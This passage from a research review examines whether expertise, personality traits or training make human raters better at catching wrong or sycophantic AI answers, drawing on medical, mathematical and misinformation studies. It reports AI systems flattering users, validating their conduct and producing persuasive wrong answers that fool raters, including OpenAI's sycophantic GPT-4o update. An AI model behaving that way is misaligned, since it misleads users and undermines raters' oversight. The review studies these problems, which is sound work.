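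The evidence is indirect because hard questions could produce the same pattern, with people discussing them for longer and still getting more of them wrong. But Recchia's own experiment, which used topics few participants knew, supports the same conclusion. Participants did worse than the model alone, and only one of those who rejected a wrong answer reported already knowing the right one.

The advantage from knowledge shrinks as models improve. Suppose a rater answers 30% of questions from memory, is right on 90% of those, and copies the model on the rest. With a model that is right 65% of the time, the rater is right 72.5% of the time, 7.5 points better than the model. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the rater is right 93.5% of the time and would have done better to copy everything. On 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, the rater would catch about 14 of the better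 model's 50 errors but overrule about 28 of its right answers.

Even this example probably overstates how much expertise helps, because it assumes that the model errs as often on questions the rater can answer as on other questions. A model that has learned most of what people know will probably make its remaining mistakes on things few raters know.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern across many tasks. When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone. A rater's knowledge therefore has to be compared with the model's, because a doctor who knows far more than the public may still know nothing useful that the model lacks.

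### Professionals who received wrong advice

Medical researchers have run the most experiments that compare levels of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

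*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table's last two columns cover scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with the AI's false alarm |
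|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammogram experiment, experience seems to have made radiologists better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, because all three experience groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. If we count every incorrect rating after a wrong suggestion as accepting that suggestion, truth sensitivity (d′) was about 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the middle group and 0.8 for the most experienced. The true figures may be higher, since some of those errors may not have matched the suggestion. Still, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

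The radiologists did not also rate the mammograms without AI, so some of these errors might have happened anyway. The first ten correct suggestions also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the figures can't be applied directly to clinical practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The brain-scan result isolates the effect of AI better because it compares the same scans with and without AI, but it rests on only 30 readings at each level of experience.

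An experienced reader can inspect the spot that an AI wrongly flags, but gets no such prompt when the AI misses something. In a 2026 experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten mammography readers examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the missed cancers when they had the tool. They typically spent 25 seconds on a case with no AI prompts and 34 seconds on a case with four or more.

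With only ten readers, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the asymmetry matters for rating text. A specialist may quickly notice a false statement about a drug but take much longer to notice that an otherwise sound answer omits a dangerous interaction.

### Less reliance is not always better judgement

Experienced professionals may follow AI less without being better at telling when it is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance averaged 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each higher band of experience, across four bands from under five years to over fifteen.

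This measure combines good and bad advice, and the AI improved accuracy overall, so relying on it less could have made an experienced pathologist less accurate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a pathologist correctly judged whether a sample was above or below 25%, then changed to the wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a pathologist corrected an error after seeing a right estimate. Some of the 38 changes may have little to do with the AI, because a pathologist who estimates the same image twice won't always give the same number.

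Data from a study of rare blood diseases can't settle whether expertise protected the specialists, although they can appear well protected. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians five cases each. After an initial diagnosis, the physicians saw ChatGPT's ten most likely diagnoses and could revise their own. Junior doctors and specialists from other fields improved until they no longer differed significantly from the haematologists, who started out well and did not improve significantly.

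When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, whether or not they saw the model's reasoning. But Yu and colleagues count unchanged and worse answers together. A list without the right diagnosis can't be expected to improve anyone's answer, so this result doesn't show how often the list misled physicians, or whether it misled the haematologists less.

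### Comparing professionals with the public

The largest comparison between professionals and the public is in dermatology. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care clinicians with several kinds of AI assistance. According to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing, while clinicians mostly caught the errors. Orson Xu, who led the study, says this is because clinicians check the AI's explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form their opinion.

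However, the difference between the groups could be partly due to their tasks. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder job of listing the diseases an image might show.

The people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it. This is a more direct clue than job titles, because unaided performance is closer to a measure of knowledge. Deferring can be sensible for someone who knows little. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one.

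But people with little knowledge may not realise when deferring to a model has made their answers worse. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students knew the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had improved their rankings.

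The evidence that familiarity with AI protects people is weaker than the evidence that medical knowledge does. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI's predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 9 points among 78 who had. That difference is small for groups of this size. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse after flawed ChatGPT advice.

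*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. It found that the cadets were less prone to over-rely on an algorithm when identifying military targets. West Point selects its cadets, trains them in military decisions and teaches them about AI, so any of these could explain the difference.

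### Specialists as graders

In most of these experiments, professionals made their own diagnosis or estimate. A rater's task is more like marking an exam, and the best-documented examples come from mathematics.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked model-written proofs as correct or incorrect, with a reference solution where one existed. They flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain, which shows that they were confident but not that they were accurate. They could also decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted, whereas an RLHF rater without that option would have to guess. The figure therefore leaves out some of the proofs most likely to fool the judges.

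Agreement between experts can also overstate their accuracy. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) uses 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers inserted errors into correct solutions and set the number of points to deduct for each error. Two experts graded the solutions independently, and their grades showed very little systematic difference. But they had a detailed marking scheme, and two graders can agree because they both missed the same error.

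Experienced graders miss errors. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants who marked the same student proofs. When the two groups disagreed, it was often because one of the graders had overlooked a mistake. A language model often identified the mistakes correctly but deducted more points for them, and it also marked students down for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip.

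In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), human experts graded 840 solutions from 14 models, and an automatic grader then graded the same solutions. The automatic grader seemed able to catch some details that people might overlook, but it sometimes missed large logical errors. The experts' grades were the standard for judging the automatic grader, so the comparison can't measure how often the experts passed a flawed proof.

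A reference solution may make up for some of the knowledge a grader lacks. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares AI graders with and without a reference solution. Of the 20 proofs on which their scores differed most, 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error. One of these proofs received seven points from the grader without the reference solution and one point from the grader with it. People may benefit in the same way, but the experiment did not include human graders.

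Programming skill gave limited protection in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The student programmers accepted 30% of the model's wrong programs even before it was trained with RLHF. People who can't program would presumably have done worse, but the team did not test any.

Specialists can be strict when they grade medical answers. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a model's recommendations on breathing support in 20 cases. They agreed with only 65% of the recommendations, although 95% matched the official guidelines. They found incorrect statements in three explanations and important omissions in six. Without an independent answer key, it's impossible to tell how many of their rejections were deserved and how many were overly strict.

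Specialists and lay people also seem to judge medical answers differently. Zada and colleagues had both groups evaluate 94 ChatGPT answers to the kinds of questions people ask when trying to diagnose themselves. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, both groups accepted 31% of the answers, and agreement between them was only 34%. These figures don't show which group accepted more wrong answers. A fair comparison would have both groups grade the same right and wrong answers, with the same time limit and without seeing the answer key.

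### Feeling like an expert

People who feel knowledgeable sometimes claim to know things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with 15 financial terms, three of which the researchers had invented, such as "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable claimed more familiarity with the invented terms, even after the researchers accounted for their scores on a financial quiz. In a similar experiment on another topic, warning people that some terms were fake did not remove the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming.

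Feeling knowledgeable seems to cause some of this overclaiming. In another experiment, some people took an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt they knew more about geography and then claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist.

Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Who falls for fake news?*, found that people who overclaimed also rated fake headlines as more accurate. This supports the possibility that overclaiming makes a rater easier to fool when a model invents a court case or a chemical, because the invention might seem familiar. Overclaiming could also make a rater harder to persuade, because people who think they already know the answer have less reason to defer.

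No experiment seems to have directly linked overclaiming to accepting wrong AI answers. Jones and colleagues found no overall link between self-rated expertise and resistance to an advisor, but they asked people how much they had studied a subject, not whether they knew about something fictional.

### When expertise helps

Knowledge protects raters best if they work out their own answer before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, both clinicians and lay people did worse if they saw its suggestion first. This is a problem for RLHF, where raters usually start by reading the model's answer. A specialist who rates answers this way may be easier to mislead than they would be in a clinic, where they see the patient first.

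Skill at checking protects raters only when they can spare the time and effort to use it. People defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Even a little extra work can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took more effort. A mathematician with five minutes for a ten-page proof may therefore have to judge it largely by how it reads, as a non-expert would.

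Years of practice are a reasonable sign that an evaluator will be harder to fool when the task closely resembles their usual work, as it did for the radiologists. They are a much weaker sign for questions at the edge of a specialist's field, where a company is most likely to need help with a strong model's answers. A short test on questions the model gets wrong would show more directly whether a candidate knows anything the model doesn't.

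## Do any traits make people less fond of sycophantic answers?

A company can test whether raters catch factual errors by giving them questions with known answers, but it is harder to test whether they favor sycophantic answers. A sycophantic answer approves of the evaluator's own opinion or conduct, so the error is pleasant and the evaluator has little reason to look for it. There may also be no answer key. Anyone can look up the mistake if a model agrees that Nice is the capital of France, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a user was wrong to leave a sibling out of a party. Without a key, researchers can't calculate a false positive rate or truth sensitivity, though they can still measure how much higher people rate an approving answer than a critical one.

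Sycophancy can also be hard to notice. According to Stanford University (2026), models rarely say outright that the user is right, and tend to express approval in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

### Agreement against correction

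In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of reply to 266 misconceptions: a convincing agreement, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections were so unhelpful. One read only "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The reward model usually scored explained corrections above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

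Five crowd workers, without internet access, also compared each answer that agreed with a misconception to the correction that came with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the experiment tests whether a persuasive falsehood can convince a bystander, not how much people like being agreed with.

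A second analysis by Sharma and colleagues covered 15,000 human choices between answers from Anthropic's training data. A match with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Neither analysis looked at the traits of the people who made the choices.

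### Advice about one's own conduct

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 adults in the United States rated advice that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the first two experiments, 1,605 of them imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply. In the third, the other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

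The table shows how many points higher people rated the approving version. They rated quality and their wish to return on a seven-point scale, and trust on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Experiment | Quality | Wish to return | Trust in its competence | Trust in its morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, imagined conflict | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Second, imagined conflict | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
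| Third, real conflict | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

These differences are modest. In the third experiment, the gap in quality ratings was about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the approving chatbot would give the higher rating roughly 59% of the time. But the approval also made people in that experiment feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

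For the third experiment, the team deliberately chose conflicts where either side might have a point, but it instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the person's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". So some of the criticism was probably undeserved, and people were right to rate it lower. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the study, the team accepts that any single human baseline is an imperfect standard for how often an AI should agree.

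The table's figures for the first experiment are for replies in a neutral, machine-like style. When both versions used the warm style of a close friend, the advantage of approval fell to about 0.2 points for quality and 0.3 for wish to return, and it disappeared for moral trust. Only the change in moral trust remained significant after correction for multiple tests. People may mind criticism less when it is kindly worded. Warmth did not change how far approval shifted people's views of the conflict.

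### Generous raters and susceptible raters

The team also recorded participants' age, gender, ethnicity, Big Five personality traits, attitudes to AI and familiarity with it. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives detailed results for what became the first and third experiments.

None of the traits significantly moderated the effect of sycophancy on ratings, though some were associated with ratings overall. In both experiments, people who were more agreeable or had more positive attitudes to AI rated quality higher and were keener to return. Men rated quality 0.31 points lower than women did in the first experiment, but there was no clear gender difference in the third.

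An invented example shows why this matters for choosing raters.

| Rater | Rating of critical answer | Rating of approving answer | Advantage of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Generous | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Resistant | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

A generous rater likes both answers more than the average rater does but prefers the sycophantic one by the same margin, so both raters would choose the same answer. Only a moderator, meaning a trait that changes the size of this preference, would help a company find raters who resist sycophancy.

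In the second experiment, the researchers told some readers that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Readers who were told it came from an AI rated it 0.64 points lower for quality and 1.09 points lower for moral trust, but an approving reply swayed their view of the conflict just as much.

A trait would need a large effect on people's preference for sycophantic answers for this study to detect it. According to the preprint, the study aimed to detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations, but 800 people in two groups give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.2, and moderators are harder to detect than average effects. Based on the published margins of error, the third experiment could reliably detect a trait only if each standard deviation changed sycophantic answers' advantage in wish to return by about 0.4 points. The average advantage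 was 0.61, so someone one standard deviation above average on the trait would have to be about two-thirds less susceptible than the average person. After correcting for the roughly 20 traits tested, the change would have to be about 0.55 points.

Approval raised men's wish to return by an estimated 0.58 points less than women's, or by roughly 0.3 points for men and 0.9 for women. This difference was significant on its own (p = 0.034) but not after correction. Even before correction, the smallest detectable gender difference was about 0.8 points, larger than the average effect.

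Across the two experiments, seven tests of whether a trait moderated a rating fell below p = 0.05, which chance could easily explain. The published corrections imply about 170 such tests, so eight or nine should fall below that threshold by chance. None of the seven results appeared in both experiments for the same trait and rating. The study is therefore good evidence against a trait that makes people nearly immune to flattery, but it can't rule out moderate differences.

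Cheng and colleagues also did not measure cognitive reflection, need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking, the most promising traits from research on false news and wrong answers. They measured each Big Five trait with only two questions, which makes moderation by personality harder to detect.

Two factors moderated the effect of approval on people's judgements about the conflict, as opposed to their ratings of the answer. In the first experiment, approval made people feel more in the right, especially if they had positive attitudes to AI, but this difference did not replicate reliably in the third. In the second experiment, approval had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective. Seeing an adviser as objective is an opinion about that adviser rather than a trait, and the approving reply may itself have encouraged it. Cheng and colleagues note that participants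 often described sycophantic models as fair or honest.

### Choosing between three chatbots

People in those experiments never saw both kinds of answer, whereas raters usually compare two answers. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a direct choice. In that study, 500 people in the United States briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One supported the person's views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned the person's reasoning. The researchers then asked people which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to.

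Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, more than twice the share who chose either alternative. Neither the order of the conversations nor the topic made a significant difference.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to say they chose their chatbot because its advice was useful. Many people may therefore have picked the sycophantic chatbot without believing its advice was better.

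Another of the team's experiments supports this reading. In it, 391 people talked with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making people feel valued (0.73), but not significantly higher for practical information (0.07). A company might reward sycophancy less if it asked raters which answer was more informative instead of which they preferred, though these experiments did not test that instruction.

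The 45.4% who chose another chatbot are not necessarily resistant to flattery. Each person chose only once, and some may have wanted a challenge on that day's problem but would want sympathy on another. The paper doesn't report whether any trait predicted the choice.

Ibrahim and colleagues did plan tests of moderators in their other experiments. How often people used AI did not change how they rated the sycophantic chatbot's support. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, agreeableness, prior trust in AI advice and the strength of social ties did not moderate any of the main outcomes. Those outcomes included how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice instead of friends and family, but not ratings of individual answers.

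### Gender, self-esteem and experience

Despite these results, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) propose several traits that could matter in *Alignment Without Understanding*, a theoretical paper with no new data. Some of the proposals concern how much flattery a user draws out of a model rather than how much the user likes it.

Their proposal about **gender** is the best supported of the three, though the support is weak. They suggest that women often respond more favourably to flattery than men, citing a 2008 experiment by Eun-Ju Lee on flattering computers. The gender difference in the third experiment by Cheng and colleagues was in the same direction but was not significant after correction, and their first experiment found no comparable difference.

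There is even less evidence for **self-esteem**. Du and colleagues suggest that users with high self-esteem may elicit more flattery, but they cite a survey of research on long conversations with language models. Their reference list also includes a 1978 study by Colman and Olver of self-esteem and flattery between people, which considers two theories that can lead to opposite predictions. People with low self-esteem might welcome praise most because they need it, or might reject it because it doesn't fit their view of themselves. Neither Cheng's team nor Ibrahim's reports a test of self-esteem as a moderator.

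**Experience with AI** has been tested more directly, and the tests found no sign that it makes people less fond of sycophantic answers. The proposal that it does relies on a 2004 experiment about flattery from computers, long before current chatbots. Cheng's team tested how often people used AI, how many systems they had used and how many they had heard of, and found that none of these moderated the effect of sycophancy on ratings. Ibrahim also tested how often people used AI and found the same. Moderate effects remain possible here too.

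### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's users showed on a much larger scale that answers can earn good ratings by approving of the user. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

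OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", as quoted in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*.

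Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off". But it had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in A/B tests, which compare users' responses to two versions, and the company went ahead.

The expert testers were looking for problems, while ordinary users were getting help with their own lives, so comparing the two groups doesn't show that experts resist flattery better. Only some testers raised concerns, and those were vague. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style and had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, so clearer instructions might have helped more than different testers.

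People did not tire of flattery in a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Participants had 12 conversations each, and those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful than others found the neutral or challenging one. Over time, they increasingly felt that it understood them. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but this may not help if people don't tire of flattery.

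## Can training make evaluators harder to fool?

OpenAI had not asked the testers of its flattering GPT-4o update to look for sycophancy. Giving testers better instructions costs less than finding testers with a different temperament. If lessons or practice made evaluators harder to fool, a company would also have less need to select them by trait.

Training can appear to work because people get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or just because they become more suspicious of every answer. Only the first helps a rater choose between two answers.

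### Games that teach the tricks of misinformation

The best-known training against false news is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players spread misinformation and win followers with six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, stirring up division, impersonating people, promoting conspiracy theories and trolling. The game is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. According to the theory, people who have encountered a weakened form of a manipulative technique should recognise and resist it later.

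In early evaluations, people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing the game *Bad News*. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. For each point on the rating scale, they plotted the share of true headlines rated at least that high against the share of false ones. The area under the curve is the probability that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one. It is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, and it doesn't change if a person only becomes more or less ready to call headlines false. It is therefore a good guide to how well someone would compare two answers. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not increase this area, but they did make players more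 inclined to call any headline false.

One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, whose discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. The average area was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and the threshold did not change significantly. Each test had only two true and six false headlines, so it measured each person's judgement crudely. Even so, the results were about ten times as likely if the game had no effect on discrimination as under the alternative the team tested.

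Supporters of inoculation have replied with a much larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies shared a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious warning signs, pooling them would not remove it.

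A milder version of the same objection applies to the critics, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also worked on the Indian replication. But a separate experiment with 353 Canadian students, which Seabrooke and colleagues list, also found more suspicion and no better discrimination. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint of a rival meta-analysis that pools 30 experiments with 30,530 people, likewise found that inoculation made people stricter without making them more discerning. Both meta-analyses used signal detection theory, so their disagreement probably comes from which experiments they included or how they modelled them.

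Even if Simchon and colleagues are right about news, raters might not benefit. None of these experiments used model answers, which rarely contain trolling or fake accounts. A game designed around the techniques of Wen's persuasive models, such as invented statistics and one-sided argument, might teach raters to reject right answers, which also contain statistics and defend one side. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* failed for a similar reason: respectable newspapers also publish polarising coverage, so readers who treat it as a warning sign will reject true stories too. They add that the game gives players little practice at recognising true news.

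People may also fail to use what they learned unless someone reminds them. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that inoculated people are better at recognising manipulation techniques when researchers ask about them directly. Their own experiments found limited effects in a social media feed, where nobody asks. Raters are somewhere in between, because they are asked to judge each answer but aren't told which trick to look for.

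### Media-literacy lessons

Media-literacy lessons teach people general ways to assess news, such as checking sources and evidence. In *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 people, the lessons reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations and improved discernment by 0.76. But the meta-analysis of prebunking (preparing people before they meet a falsehood) found that media-literacy training only made people stricter.

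The way researchers measure discernment may explain part of this conflict. Many subtract people's average rating of false headlines from their average rating of true ones. Seabrooke and colleagues object that this difference can change when only the threshold has moved. For example, a reader with a truth sensitivity of 1 and a very lenient threshold of −1 accepts 93% of true headlines and 69% of false ones, a difference of 24 percentage points. If a lesson moves the threshold to 0 and changes nothing else, the reader accepts 69% of true headlines and 31% of false ones, a difference of 38 points. Measured discernment rises even though the reader is no better at picking the true headline out of a pair.

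There is less evidence on how long the effects last. In the prebunking meta-analysis, improvements in discrimination became evident after three to four weeks, along with a stricter threshold. Such a delay would be surprising, and the experiments with long follow-ups may have differed from the others in their lessons or participants, so this is weak evidence of a lasting benefit.

### Lessons about AI

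AI-literacy lessons are closer to a rater's work because they explain how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. To find out whether the lessons help, researchers need to measure both over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones).

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short AI literacy text with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. The others also read about how it works, what its limitations are and how to use it well, which took them about four minutes in total. All the students then decided whether to use ChatGPT's solution to each of eight maths puzzles. Four of the solutions were wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the groups'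 average rates.

| Text | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Truth sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| AI-literacy lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

The lesson made students reject significantly more right answers. They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but that fall was not significant. These results suggest the lesson made students more suspicious and, if anything, less discerning. But the sample is too small to rule out a real benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in acceptance of wrong answers runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The lesson may also have failed to teach its most relevant part, ChatGPT's limitations. Students who read it felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed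 about its limitations.

Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, as slower people did in *Raising the Stakes*. Telling raters to take their time might therefore have much the same effect as telling them to be suspicious.

Puppart and Aru cite a more encouraging result from an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. Puppart and Aru suggest the results may differ because people trust a real chatbot differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments. The difference could also be due to chance, since the newer study had only 36 students.

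Longer, more practical teaching has produced better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. The problems came with suggested prompts, half of which left out important information.

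Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. The two groups accepted similar shares of the complete prompts (74.4% and 79.2%, respectively). The workshop group's truth sensitivity for prompts was higher (0.53 against 0.28), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are more relevant to raters. Complete prompts usually led to good answers and incomplete ones to poor answers, and the workshop group's judgements of correctness followed this difference more closely (p = 0.012). Workshop pupils also asked a follow-up question about twice as often after accepting an incomplete prompt.

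This is some of the best evidence that teaching can improve people's judgement of model answers, but it isn't strong. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also don't know whether the benefit lasted more than two days.

The questionnaires measured pupils' attitudes to AI and their reported awareness of their own thinking, but neither predicted how pupils handled the chatbot or how well they scored. Many of the trait measures in other studies were similarly poor predictors.

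Other trials measure outcomes less relevant to rating answers. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested an animation and a set of images with 592 Australian adults. Their main outcome was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT health questions, but people can become more careful about asking without getting better at spotting wrong answers.

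### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The physicians who still reasoned worse after flawed advice had taken a much longer course, with 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

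The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual reference sources. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three graders, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

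Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been even larger among those who read the wrong advice.

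The comparison group received correct advice on the same cases, so some of this loss may reflect the help that group got rather than harm from misleading advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison. It shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the problem, but it can't show whether the training had any effect, because untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30.

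### Teaching raters a shared standard

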